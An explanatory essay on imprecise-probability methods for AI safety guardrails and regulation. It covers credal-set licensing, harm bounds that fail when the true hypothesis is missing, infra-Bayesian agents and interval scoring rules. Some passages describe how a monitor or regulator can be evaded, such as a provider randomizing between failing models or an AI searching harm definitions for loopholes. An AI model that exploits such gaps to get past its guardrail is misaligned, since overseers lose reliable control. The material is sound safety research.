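Some regulators may want developers to prove compliance, since developers know more about their models. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows that credal sets determine when such a scheme can work perfectly. In this scheme, the credal set contains ways a model might behave that the regulator forbids, so it does not represent anybody's beliefs about harm.

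The regulator cannot look inside a model and sees only evidence, such as its errors on test cases. Each provider has a probability distribution over the evidence its model would produce. The regulator charges an entry fee and offers a menu of licences, each of which caps the provider's earnings for each possible piece of evidence. Singh and colleagues want a menu where no provider with a forbidden distribution expects to earn back the fee from any licence, and every compliant provider expects a profit from at least one. They prove that such a menu exists if and only if the forbidden distributions form a credal set, meaning a closed and convex set.

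Convexity matters because a provider can switch at random between two models. Its expected earnings from a licence are then the average of what the two models would earn, so if neither model can expect to recover the fee, the mixture can't either. If a mixture of two forbidden models counts as compliant, the regulator must therefore either exclude a compliant provider or offer a licence on which one of the forbidden models would profit. Conversely, if the forbidden set is closed and convex, a flat boundary can separate it from any compliant distribution, and the regulator can turn that boundary into a licence.

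Suppose a regulator requires an error rate below 10% for each of two groups of users. Model A has error rates of 18% for the first group and 0% for the second, and model B has the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each case to A or B with equal probability has a 9% error rate for both groups and passes without improving either model. Singh and colleagues treat this as a way around the rule. One could reply that both groups do get an error rate that the rule allows. Either way, no menu of licences can admit the mixture and exclude both A and B.

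Most checklists have the same problem, because failing any one item means failing the checklist, and the union of several forbidden sets is usually not convex. A limit on a model's average rate of harm is enforceable in this sense, but a limit on its rate in the worst-affected group usually isn't. The regulator could also forbid all mixtures of forbidden distributions, but that would exclude a provider whose single model has a 9% error rate for both groups. It could instead replace the worst-group limit with a limit on a weighted average, but that is a different requirement.

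For every licence on the menu, the upper prevision of its earnings, meaning the highest expected earnings across the forbidden set, must not exceed the fee. Dividing a licence's earnings by the most that any licence can pay turns the licence into a statistical test. A forbidden provider passes this test with probability at most the fee divided by that maximum. In one experiment the fee was 15 and the maximum was 250, so this probability was at most 6%.

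That experiment used photographs of birds, and 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appeared against water. The forbidden set consisted of mixtures of random guessing and a conventionally trained model, which tends to rely on the background. As the number of test cases grew, a model trained to do well on its worst group reached the maximum of 250, while a conventionally trained one did not earn back its fee. The test was easy because the researchers built the forbidden set from the kind of model they wanted to keep out, whereas a regulator would have to describe failures it had not yet seen.

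The theorem also assumes that providers are rational and know their own distributions, because the scheme relies on forbidden providers choosing to stay away. A developer that can't rule out that its model has reached a danger level doesn't know whether it is forbidden, so it might in good faith buy a licence for a model that the regulator meant to exclude.

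## When the true hypothesis is not in the set

The Bayesian harm bound is guaranteed only if the true hypothesis is on the guardrail's list with a prior weight above zero, an assumption statisticians call realizability. A hypothesis missing from the list has a weight of zero, and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the evidence. No positive α is then small enough to meet the theorem's condition, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

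### A missing hypothesis at the water utility

Suppose the engineers rule out two of the five hypotheses about the update. They drop hypothesis 3 because the utility has none of the older controllers, and hypothesis 5 because the manufacturer confirms that it wrote the code. Nobody thinks of hypothesis 4, the disabled shutdown logic, which is the true one.

The list now contains only hypothesis 1 (a routine fix), with a rescaled weight of 0.71 and a harm probability of 0.001, and hypothesis 2 (a small fault), with a rescaled weight of 0.29 and a harm probability of 0.01. The bound is 0.01, below the cutoff of 0.045, so the guardrail allows the update. The real probability of harm is 0.6. If the agent sent the update to 25 similar utilities, the bound would imply an average of at most 0.25 harmed utilities, but the true average would be 15. Lowering α would not help, because the plausible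 set already includes everything on the list.

Evidence may not help either. Suppose the engineers make ten trial installations and six cause harm. Harm is ten times as probable under hypothesis 2 as under hypothesis 1, so the weight of hypothesis 2 rises above 0.99999, but the bound is still 0.01. Yet under hypothesis 2, the probability of six or more harms in ten trials is about two in ten billion. An engineer would see that neither hypothesis fits, but posterior weights only compare the hypotheses on the list. The guardrail needs a separate check, such as refusing everything when the evidence would be very surprising under every hypothesis it has.

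That check works only if the missing hypothesis affects the test results. Disabled shutdown logic might make no difference until somebody needs to stop the pumps. If no test includes a shutdown, all ten installations are harmless and hypothesis 1 gains weight.

The bound can still hold when the true hypothesis is missing if another hypothesis in the set predicts at least as much harm. If the engineers had kept hypothesis 5, its harm probability of 0.9 would have made up for the missing hypothesis 4. But the theorem protects only the weight of the true hypothesis, and a few harmless tests would have removed hypothesis 5 from the plausible set.

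### Could any list contain the truth?

The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues explicitly requires realizability. They defend this requirement by noting that their system can express hypotheses in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of any length. They rely on the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any calculation that follows mechanical rules, and conclude that their system could express every known scientific model.

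Even an expressible hypothesis can have too little weight to matter. If the prior halves the weight for each extra bit, as in Bengio's 2024 post, a hypothesis that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be even smaller. A complete description of a water utility, its software and its operators would take far more than 1,000 bits.

Other researchers doubt that a usable set of hypotheses could contain the truth. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that the world contains the learner and other systems at least as complex, so no set of hypotheses small enough to compute with can describe it exactly. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) illustrate the problem with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that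 the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself fall outside it, and then at least one player faces a strategy they had ruled out.

A guardrail and an agent that learns from the guardrail's refusals are in much the same position. A hypothesis that describes the agent exactly has to describe how the agent models the guardrail, and the guardrail includes that hypothesis. These objections concern lists of hypotheses that a computer can work with, which is the kind the guardrail needs. The Church-Turing argument concerns what somebody could write down in principle, so the objections and the argument may both be right.

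### Other conditions on the list and on harm

The theorem also requires the list to be countable, meaning that its hypotheses can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, possibly without end. Every hypothesis on such a list can have a positive weight, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The set of all harm rates between 0 and 1 is too large for this, so almost every rate must have a weight of zero. The set of all computer programs is countable because each program is a finite string of symbols.

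The failure is mild when only one rate is unknown. Suppose the list contains rates in steps of 0.001 and the true rate is 0.0454. With enough independent data, the posterior concentrates on 0.045, and the guardrail allows an action that exceeds the cutoff by 0.0004. For well-behaved families with a fixed number of unknown quantities, other theorems show that the posterior converges to the true values. Bengio and colleagues say that when this happens is a delicate question for uncountable sets in general.

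The harm event H also has to be defined precisely enough for every hypothesis to give it a probability. For example, "the utility loses water pressure" needs a threshold and a duration. The harm bound paper treats different readings of an ambiguous definition as different hypotheses, so realizability also requires the set to include the reading the designers intended. Even a correct bound covers only H, so if H is limited to the first day, the bound does not cover contamination that appears after three days. Bengio and colleagues describe the choice of H as a difficult normative question and add that a definition able to withstand an AI's search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

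### Settling for the closest hypothesis

If the true hypothesis is missing, the guardrail could rely on the hypothesis closest to it. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues suggest measuring closeness by relative entropy. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an observation's true probability to its probability under the hypothesis, averaged over all possible observations using the true probabilities. It is zero for a perfect hypothesis and grows as the hypothesis's predictions get worse. As data accumulate, the posterior weight moves to the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy.

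They state this result only for the weights, not for the harm bound. If one hypothesis is closest to the true one, the algebra of the bound for independent data shows that the guardrail's figure is eventually at least as high as that hypothesis's harm probability. The assumption that the closest hypothesis does not understate harm then replaces realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is in the set.

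The definition of relative entropy does not support that assumption. Suppose the engineers see only whether each trial installation logs a warning, and the true warning rate is 20%.

| | Rate of warnings | Relative entropy per log | Harm probability on the live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (not on the list) | 20% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Hypothesis A | 19% | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| Hypothesis B | 30% | 0.0257 | 0.7 |

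After 1,000 logs, the evidence typically favours A over B by a factor of about 100 billion. The guardrail drops B and uses a bound of 0.001. B was wrong about the warnings and nearly right about harm, but the data did not include harm on the live system.

Recording harm in the logs helps less than one might expect, because rare events contribute little to the average. Suppose harm occurs in 1% of trials. One hypothesis has the correct warning rate but puts harm at 0.01%, and another has the correct harm rate but puts warnings at 35%. If warnings and harm are independent, the relative entropies are 0.036 and 0.054 respectively, so the evidence favours the hypothesis that understates harm a hundredfold.

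### Reserving weight for the unknown

Designers can also set aside a share ε of the probability for hypotheses nobody has thought of, as in the ε-contaminated sets described earlier. In the worst case, the unknown hypothesis makes harm certain, so the upper probability of harm from any action is at least ε. With ε at 0.01 and the cutoff C at 0.001, the guardrail refuses every action, including reading a pressure gauge. To allow any action at that cutoff, the designers have to be at least 99.9% confident that their list of hypotheses is complete.

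A reserve small enough to permit some actions may be too small to prevent the failure at the water utility. With ε at 0.01, the bound on the probability of harm from the update rises from 0.01 to about 0.02, and the guardrail still allows the update. The reserve would have to exceed 0.035 to cause a refusal. The reserve replaces the assumption of realizability with the assumption that the probability of a missing hypothesis is at most ε, and it protects only against the average effect of such omissions. When the true hypothesis is missing, the probability of harm can be far above the bound.

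Past cases could support a value of ε. If engineers reviewed 200 earlier updates and found that none had behaved in a way their list didn't cover, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.015 on the rate of such surprises. A limit of 0.001 would require about 3,000 reviewed updates with no surprises, and it would apply to the next update only if that update resembled them.

It is also unclear how ε should change when evidence arrives. An unknown hypothesis makes no definite predictions, so the worst case is one that gave the evidence a probability of one. Suppose the known hypotheses gave a detailed log a combined probability of one in 1,000, which is unremarkable for a log with many entries. With ε at 0.01, updating on this log raises the upper probability of harm to at least 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 0.91. The designers can prevent this by holding ε fixed or by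 restricting what an unknown hypothesis may predict, but the evidence doesn't determine how they should do so.

The floor can disappear if the guardrail compares allowing with refusing. Under Gamma-minimax, the unknown hypothesis adds the same loss, ε × L, to the worst case of each option. The two terms cancel, so the comparison doesn't account for unknown dangers of acting. Taking the worst case of the difference in loss between allowing and refusing keeps the floor, because under the unknown hypothesis, harm might occur only if the guardrail allows the action. A designer who wants protection from unknown dangers of acting therefore has to accept the floor.

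### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Each hypothesis so far has given an exact probability for every observation. A partial hypothesis instead gives a credal set for each action and doesn't specify which distribution in the set is correct. The true hypothesis can be missing from the list, as long as its distributions lie inside the credal sets of a partial hypothesis on the list.

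For the water utility, the engineers could write two partial hypotheses about what happens once the update is on a system.

| Partial hypothesis | How often a stop command works | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| The operators can stop the pumps | At least 95% of the time | 0 to 0.03 |
| Something prevents them from stopping the pumps | At most half the time | 0 to 1 |

Hypothesis 4 falls inside the second set, although nobody thought of disabled shutdown logic. The upper probability of harm starts at 1, so the guardrail refuses the update. The engineers then install the update on a test system and send ten stop commands. If all ten work, that result has a probability of at least 0.60 under the first hypothesis and at most 0.001 under the second. Dropping the second hypothesis lowers the bound to 0.03, and the guardrail allows the update. If the shutdown logic is disabled, the commands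 fail and the guardrail keeps refusing.

Instead of realizability, this approach assumes that at least one partial hypothesis is true. A world in which stop commands work 80% of the time belongs to neither set in the table. The engineers could close the gap by widening the second set to "less than 95% of the time", but telling the two sets apart would then take many more tests. At the extreme, they could include the hypothesis that anything can happen, which is always true, but the guardrail would then refuse everything.

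The proof of the harm bound doesn't carry over directly, because a partial hypothesis gives each observation a range of probabilities instead of a single value. If Bayes' rule used the top of the range, the hypothesis "anything can happen" would give every observation a probability of 1 and soon outweigh the other hypotheses. If it used the bottom, the weight on that hypothesis would fall to zero after one observation. Bengio and colleagues would like to derive bounds from partial explanations, which they hope could remove the need to put prior weight on one correct model of everything.

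### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose hypotheses are partial. The agent scores each policy by its worst expected reward within each hypothesis. It can then average these scores across hypotheses if it has meaningful weights for them, or take the lowest score if it has none.

Its update rule addresses the conflict with the unreliable monitoring tool, where Gamma-minimax favoured allowing the update beforehand but refusing it after either prediction. Ordinary updating discards the outcomes that did not happen, whereas infra-Bayesian updating keeps their expected value as a fixed amount attached to each distribution.

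Suppose the tool predicts harm, and let q again be the probability that it is right. Before the prediction, allowing the update had an expected loss of 20 (in thousands of dollars). For each q, the guardrail keeps the part of that loss from the case in which the tool predicted no harm, which is 20 × (1 − q). Allowing the update now adds 20 × q, so the total is 20 whatever q is. Refusing instead adds 45 times the probability of a warning, which brings the total to about 48 when q is 0.25. The guardrail therefore allows the update, as it planned to. The drawbacks of this consistency are that the guardrail disregards a warning and that what it carries forward depends on the losses as well as the evidence.

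Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working reinforcement-learning agent of this kind, for simple problems with a few options to choose from. Updating never adds corners to a set, so the agent needs to store only the corners. When they gave it a single distribution, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four test problems.

In another test, one arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An adversary may change both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents had priors concentrated on one corner of the allowed range, and some of them chose the first arm. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm, so this test mainly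 shows that a Bayesian agent can do badly when its prior is badly chosen.

In the experiment most relevant to a guardrail, an agent chooses between two arms without knowing which is which. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm is a trap that also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky and plans for the worse case. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows the true world.

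| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent lost about as much as it would have by pulling the worse arm 99 times. It avoided the better arm because that arm would be the trap in a risky world. The Bayesian agent lost about 15 points per run on average to catastrophes, which occurred in 1.5% of its runs, so in those worlds the infra-Bayesian agent's caution lost more points than it saved.

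Both agents had the true world among their hypotheses in every run, so the experiment shows the effect of a prior that gives the truth too little weight. It doesn't test a missing hypothesis. Aryal and colleagues also ran the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent chose the best policy, but it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems whose state doesn't change, so it is still far from a utility's control system.

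### The cost of computing with partial hypotheses

Kosoy and Pathak study how much computation such learning needs. In their robust bandit game, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. In each round, the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's set under the true hypothesis, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. Regret compares the learner's total reward with the total someone could guarantee if they knew the true partial hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. This target is lower than the best reward available in the actual world, so the learner can reach it without a complete model.

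An efficient algorithm exists for one case, in which the arms and outcomes are points in balls and linear equations connect each arm to its possible average outcomes. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall per round is about 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million. The algorithm doesn't have to learn the whole hypothesis, because it can ignore possibilities that the adversary never uses.

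Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, meaning that the computing time of every known method grows explosively in the worst cases. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all ways to divide a total among several categories. In these cases, finding the arm with the best guaranteed reward is hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis. A guardrail has an easier task, because the agent has already proposed an arm and finding the worst case for one arm is straightforward in these problems. But the guardrail still has to learn the sets, and Kosoy and Pathak construct a case where learning is hard even though finding the best arm is easy.

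This kind of learner would also be dangerous as a guardrail. It is optimistic about arms it knows little about, and the simpler version deliberately plays an arm when no outcome fits its current guess about that arm. Low total regret doesn't rule out disasters. If rewards range from 0 to 1, a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds could come from 1,000 rounds with the worst possible outcome.

### Searching for ways things could go wrong

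The engineers can also look for missing hypotheses before they trust the bound. They could ask a separate team, or another AI, to find ways the update could stop the pumps. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues includes a network with a similar role, the Explainer, which is trained alongside the Predictor. The Explainer generates statements that may be relevant to a question, such as "the update disables the shutdown logic", and the Predictor estimates how probable each one is. The system can then average over several sets of statements, so an alarming statement with little weight barely changes the answer.

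A guardrail that uses the harm bound needs a weight for each new hypothesis. Basing that weight on old evidence is risky, because the searchers may have shaped the hypothesis to fit that evidence, and many such hypotheses could push the true one out of the plausible set. The engineers can instead restart from the date they add the hypothesis. For example, they could give hypothesis 4 a weight of 0.02 and reduce the other weights by 2%. The theorem then applies from that date, with these weights as the prior. With δ at 0.05, α has to be below 0.001 for the theorem to cover hypothesis 4.

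The bound jumps from 0.01 to 0.6, and the guardrail blocks the update. The engineers now also know to run trials that call for a shutdown. If α is 0.0009 and hypothesis 4 predicts harm in 60% of such trials, four harmless ones remove it from the set. Ten trials that never called for a shutdown would have provided no evidence about it.

This approach replaces realizability with the assumption that the search finds the true hypothesis, or one that stays in the set and predicts at least as much harm. Comparing two independent searches gives some idea of how much they missed. Suppose one team finds ten dangerous hypotheses and another finds eight, with four in common. The second team found 40% of the first team's list. If it also found 40% of all the dangerous hypotheses, there are about 20, and the two teams together have missed about six. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way,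 by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same things. Engineers who trained on the same past accidents will think of the same causes, and two language models trained on largely the same text may also miss the same ones.

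## Is a bound easier to justify than a point estimate?

Searching for missing hypotheses helps any guardrail, because a posterior average over an incomplete list can be as wrong as a worst case over that list. Once designers have a list, they have to defend different claims depending on whether they use the average or the worst case.

If the harm probability is 0.0411, then it is at most 0.045, but the reverse does not follow. Anyone who can defend an estimate can therefore defend a bound at or above it. This simplest argument for bounds is correct, but it leaves out the figure's purpose, which is to decide whether a guardrail should let an action go ahead.

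A guardrail that uses the posterior average allows the water utility's update only if that average is at most 0.045. A guardrail that uses the highest probability allows it only if every hypothesis it consults gives a probability of at most 0.045, in which case any weighted average of those probabilities is also at most 0.045. Given the same hypotheses, the worst-case guardrail therefore never allows an action that the averaging guardrail would refuse. This makes the bound a weaker claim than the average when it is used to refuse an action, but a stronger one when it is used to allow an action.

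Using a bound instead of a point estimate mainly shifts the burden of proof. With an average, people who fear harm have to argue for giving it enough weight, while with a worst case, people who want the action have to argue that no plausible hypothesis predicts harm. AI companies accepted a similar burden when they strengthened safeguards for models whose danger they could not rule out. The reason to accept this shift is that an allowed harm can be far worse than a refusal, not that a bound needs less evidence.

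### Weights and membership

Seamus Bradley argues for using sets of probabilities in a 2019 chapter on validating computer simulations. When modellers don't know the value of a quantity, they often treat every value in its range as equally probable. This looks neutral, but it can make the values of a related quantity unequally probable. For example, if all the speeds at which ice might fall through a cloud are equally probable, the times it might spend in the cloud are not.

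The choice of which quantity to treat as equally probable can change a guardrail's decision. Suppose engineers know only that a fault occurs once in every 10 to 1,000 installations of an update. If they treat every number from 10 to 1,000 as equally probable, the average harm probability is about 0.005, and the guardrail allows the update. If they treat every rate from 0.001 to 0.1 as equally probable, the average is about 0.05, and the guardrail blocks it. Nothing they know favours either choice, but the upper probability is 0.1 in both cases.

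They still have to defend the range, though. If they had said "once in every 25 to 1,000 installations", the upper probability would be 0.04 and the guardrail would allow the update. Defending one end of a range takes less work than defending a whole distribution over it. The saving is smallest for rare harms, because nobody knows where the extreme end lies.

The plausible set still depends on prior weights, but less precisely. With α at 0.0004 and δ at 0.05, the harm bound theorem covers any true hypothesis whose prior weight is above 0.008. The guarantee would still hold if the designers' weight of 0.04 for hypothesis 4 (the disabled shutdown logic) were five times too high. The posterior average is much more sensitive to errors in the weights, since moving a hundredth of the total weight to hypothesis 4 reverses the decision. But the weight of 0.01 for hypothesis 5 (code from an attacker)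 can be only a quarter too high for the theorem to cover it.

One advantage of the average is that it doesn't depend on how finely the designers divide their hypotheses. With α at 0.03, the plausible set contains hypotheses 1 to 4 and the bound is 0.6. Suppose a careful engineer replaces hypothesis 3 (a conflict with older controllers) with four hypotheses, one for each model of controller, each with a weight of 0.025. She also replaces hypothesis 4 with two, one for each version of the shutdown software, each with a weight of 0.02. The harm probabilities stay the same and the posterior average is still 0.0411, but none of the six new hypotheses has enough weight to enter the set. The bound falls to 0.01, and the guardrail allows the update.

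The theorem still holds, because dividing a hypothesis lowers the prior weight of the true version, and α has to fall with it. To cover hypothesis 4, α has to be below 0.002 before the division and below 0.001 after it. The safety decision therefore depends, oddly, on how finely the list is divided, and anyone who defends a value of α must also defend that division.

Supporters of bounds also point out that designers can push errors towards caution. Rounding every harm probability up can only raise the highest one. An average also depends on weights, which designers can't all round up because they have to add up to 1. Moving weight from hypothesis 5 to hypothesis 4, for example, lowers the average. The bound's advantage comes only from not needing weights, since rounding up the harm probabilities raises an average too. The argument also assumes that refusing is the safer error, which is false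 when the update would fix a flaw that attackers are using.

### Keeping disagreement

Averaging can hide a disagreement that matters. Lohn cites two groups of forecasters whose estimates, 0.001 and 0.25, average about 0.13, which neither group believes. In Bradley's example, a planner runs many climate models to decide how high to build flood defences. The average is a moderate rise in sea level, so the planner may build for that and not choose defences that can be extended later, even though some of the models predict a large rise.

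Averaging experts' distributions can also produce a belief that none of them holds. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two experts agree that two events are independent. One gives the events probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.8. In the average of their distributions, each event has a probability of 0.5, but learning that the second has happened raises the probability of the first to 0.56. If the events were operators missing a bad update and the shutdown logic failing, the average would imply that the two failures tend to occur together, which both experts deny.

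A credal set is convex, so it contains the same average. Schervish and his co-authors therefore prefer sets that may leave such averages out. Leaving them out makes no difference to a guardrail that uses only the highest probability. With or without the average, the highest probability that both failures happen is 0.48, the second expert's figure.

The argument from disagreement is a good one about what to report, but someone who has to act still needs a rule for turning the disagreement into a decision. Under the worst-case rule, that decision always follows the most alarmed expert's estimate. Bradley accepts that one can go too far, since the climate scenarios that fit the models range from an ice age to everyone dying of heatstroke.

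### Calibration, coverage and the bound that is always true

A point estimate is calibrated if, for example, harm follows 2% of the actions that received an estimate of 0.02. Researchers could measure a bound's coverage in the exploding bandit because they had written the game and knew the true harm probabilities. At a utility, an update either causes harm or doesn't, and nobody observes the probability. Bengio and colleagues even allow for data that never record harm, with a language model perhaps supplying the rule for which outcomes count as harmful. In that case engineers can't check calibration or coverage.

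Where there are records of harm, engineers can check interval forecasts for a version of calibration. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines such forecasts as calibrated if the number of events lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper probabilities. A guardrail that gave each of 1,000 actions a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 0.02 would meet this definition with up to 20 harms.

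As the paper notes, a forecaster who always says "between 0 and 1" always passes the test, because the test checks only whether a bound is true. To allow anything, a guardrail needs a bound that is both true and below C. This is the main argument that bounds only move the burden of proof.

The totals, like average coverage in the bandit experiment, can hide errors on dangerous actions. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 actions have a harm probability of 0.001 and the other 100 have one of 0.1. About 11 harms will follow, well under the limit of 20, although the bound is five times too low for the 100 dangerous actions. A correct bound can also fail the test. If 100 actions each have a harm probability of exactly 0.01, and the upper probability is also 0.01, the total is 1, but two or more harms will happen about 26% of the time. The paper suggests turning point forecasts into intervals by adding a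 margin that may shrink as forecasts accumulate, and a similar margin would help here.

A bound takes fewer trials to justify than a point estimate, but that doesn't help when both numbers are out of reach. About three million harmless trials would support a bound of one in a million. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within half its value either way would take about 15 million trials, roughly five times as many, because the trials have to produce about 15 harms. Even that saving depends on the true rate being well below the bound. If the true rate were one in two million, there would be only about a 22% chance of seeing no harm in three million trials.

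A single surprising event doesn't refute a bound or a point estimate. If a guardrail allows an action with an upper probability of 0.01 and harm follows, the bound may still be right, since it allows for harm in up to 1 in 100 such actions. Even if the bound is right, three or more harms in 100 independent actions would happen up to 8% of the time. Five or more would happen at most about once in 300 sets of 100 actions, which would be strong evidence against the bound, but the utility would have to suffer those harms to get it.

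If 100 actions with an estimated harm probability of 0.05 all turn out harmless, the estimate looks wrong, because this would happen only 0.6% of the time if it were correct. The same record is no evidence against an upper bound of 0.05. Observed frequencies can therefore show that a bound is too low but never that it is too high. This is tolerable for safety, since a bound that is too low is the dangerous kind of error, but it means that a guardrail can refuse far too much for years without failing a test based on frequencies.

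### What engineers can check

Engineers can test their method of building hypothesis sets on faults that are common enough to count, such as failed installations, false alarms and brief drops in pressure. They would build the set as they do for H and compare the upper probabilities with the number of faults, separately for each kind of action. If the bounds turn out too low for brief pressure drops, nobody should trust them for a total loss of pressure. If the bounds hold, the engineers have learned less about rare faults, because they know more about what causes common ones.

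Engineers can run a more direct test on past incidents. For each one, they can rebuild the set from what was known the day before and see whether the guardrail would have refused the action. If it would have refused all 20 harmful actions in a sample of 20, the 95% upper limit on the share it misses is about 14%. They would also have to test harmless actions, since a guardrail that refuses everything would refuse all 20 too. The main danger is hindsight, because engineers who know how an incident ended will think of the right hypothesis, and so will a language model that has read about it.

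Each hypothesis should also fit the ordinary data, but a good fit supports only short-range predictions. Bradley describes a simulation by Frigg and colleagues in which a model's error over one step is always less than one part in a thousand. The system is chaotic, so the errors grow, and about eight steps ahead all the model's forecasts can lie in the lower half of the possible range while all the true outcomes lie in the upper half. A set of such models would give a narrow range that misses the true outcomes.

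Sensitivity to the list is cheap to check. The engineers can remove hypotheses, rescale the remaining weights and see whether the decision changes.

| Hypotheses removed | Posterior average | Decision by the average | Highest probability | Decision by the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.041 | Allow | 0.9 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0.101 | Refuse | 0.9 | Refuse |
| 4 | 0.018 | Allow | 0.9 | Refuse |
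| 5 | 0.032 | Allow | 0.6 | Refuse |
| 4 and 5 | 0.009 | Allow | 0.05 | Refuse |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.004 | Allow | 0.01 | Allow |

The worst-case refusal still holds when any two hypotheses are removed, so a critic would have to discredit at least three to overturn it. But adding one credible hypothesis can reverse a worst-case permission, and removing hypotheses can never reveal that. This check can therefore show that a refusal is well supported, but it is a poor test of a permission.

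Outside reviewers can suggest hypotheses to add to the set, and a missing hypothesis is easier to argue about than a weight. A pump engineer can object that the set omits the case where the update disables the shutdown logic, and the designers can answer. It is much harder to argue for or against a weight of 0.06 instead of 0.04. Reviewers could also criticise an average for omitting a hypothesis, but the designers could respond by adding it with a tiny weight, which would change the result very little.

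The designers need a rule for accepting new hypotheses, or anybody could block any action by adding one. They could ask each challenger to describe a test that would count against the proposed hypothesis. Hypothesis 4 passes, because a trial that calls for a shutdown would test it. The hypothesis that an attacker's code waits for a working utility fails, although it might be true. A rule strict enough to exclude frivolous hypotheses will also exclude some dangerous possibilities.

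### Scoring an interval

Scoring rules test forecasters in another way, by penalizing each forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. Someone who believes that harm has a probability of 0.02 and reports x expects a penalty of 0.02 × (1 − x)² + 0.98 × x². This is smallest when x is 0.02, so the forecaster does best by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if only the honest report ever minimizes the expected penalty.

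In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) proved that no single-number score does the same for someone who reports a lower and an upper probability. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) describe the consequence for continuous scores, which change smoothly with the forecast. Such a score either gives up the incentive to be honest or rates some imprecise forecasts worse than more precise ones, whatever happens.

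A simplified argument shows why. For a yes-or-no event, every report earns two possible penalties, one if harm happens and one if it doesn't. Plot them against each other, and the Brier penalties for point forecasts from 0 to 1 form a continuous curve. An interval's pair of penalties has to lie somewhere:

- If it lies on the curve, some point forecast earns exactly the same penalties.
- If it lies on the worse side, some point forecast does at least as well in both cases and better in one of them.
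- If it lies on the better side, the interval beats some point forecast in both cases, so a person who honestly believes that point forecast should report the interval instead.

One natural way to score an interval forecast is to average the Brier penalties for its two ends, but this can favor a point forecast whether or not harm happens. For an interval from 0.01 to 0.05, the average penalty is 0.9413 if harm happens and 0.0013 if it doesn't. A point forecast of 0.03 has lower penalties of 0.9409 and 0.0009.

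Philosophers disagree about what the theorem implies. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of it to argue that Jim Joyce can't hold both that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and that they should often be imprecise. Singh and his co-authors report that Konek instead takes the lack of such a score to reflect what imprecision is. The theorem doesn't show that an upper bound is false or unsafe to use, but it does remove a convenient tool, because developers train predictors by minimising scores of this kind. A network that outputs intervals needs some other training target, and if that target rewards both coverage and narrowness, somebody has to decide how to weigh them against each other.

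Schervish and colleagues show that a strictly proper score can still reveal a forecaster's set of probabilities if the forecaster lists every E-admissible point forecast, meaning every forecast that is best under at least one probability in the set. That list is exactly the set. If the forecaster uses maximality instead, the list also includes the values in any gaps between those probabilities. If the forecaster uses Gamma-maximin, they give a single number, which depends on the score.

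Under the Brier score, a Gamma-maximin forecaster whose probabilities all lie below one half reports the highest of them, called the upper probability. Someone with an interval from 0.01 to 0.05 therefore reports 0.05. With an interval from 0.001 to 0.9, the same forecaster reports 0.5, which is below the upper probability but above any reasonable cutoff. A guardrail with a cutoff C below one half would therefore make the same decision as if it had been given the upper probability. But this relies on the forecaster using that rule, which can't be confirmed from the score.

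Comparing forecasters by their average penalty would also favour the wrong ones. Suppose the true harm probability is 0.001. Reporting a cautious 0.05 instead of the truth raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.0024, while carelessly reporting 0 raises it by only 0.000001. A team that picks the guardrail with the best Brier score may therefore pick one that treats rare harms as impossible.

Singh and his co-authors go further by considering a demanding honesty requirement, that the true report do at least as well as any other under every probability in the forecaster's set. They prove that only a score that ignores the report can meet it. For a forecaster who considers every probability from 0 to 1 possible, the true report is the vacuous interval, which includes certain harm and certain safety. The vacuous report must therefore do at least as well as every other report whether or not harm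 occurs. A forecaster with a narrower set must do at least as well by reporting that set as by reporting the vacuous interval. Both conditions can hold only if all reports tie.

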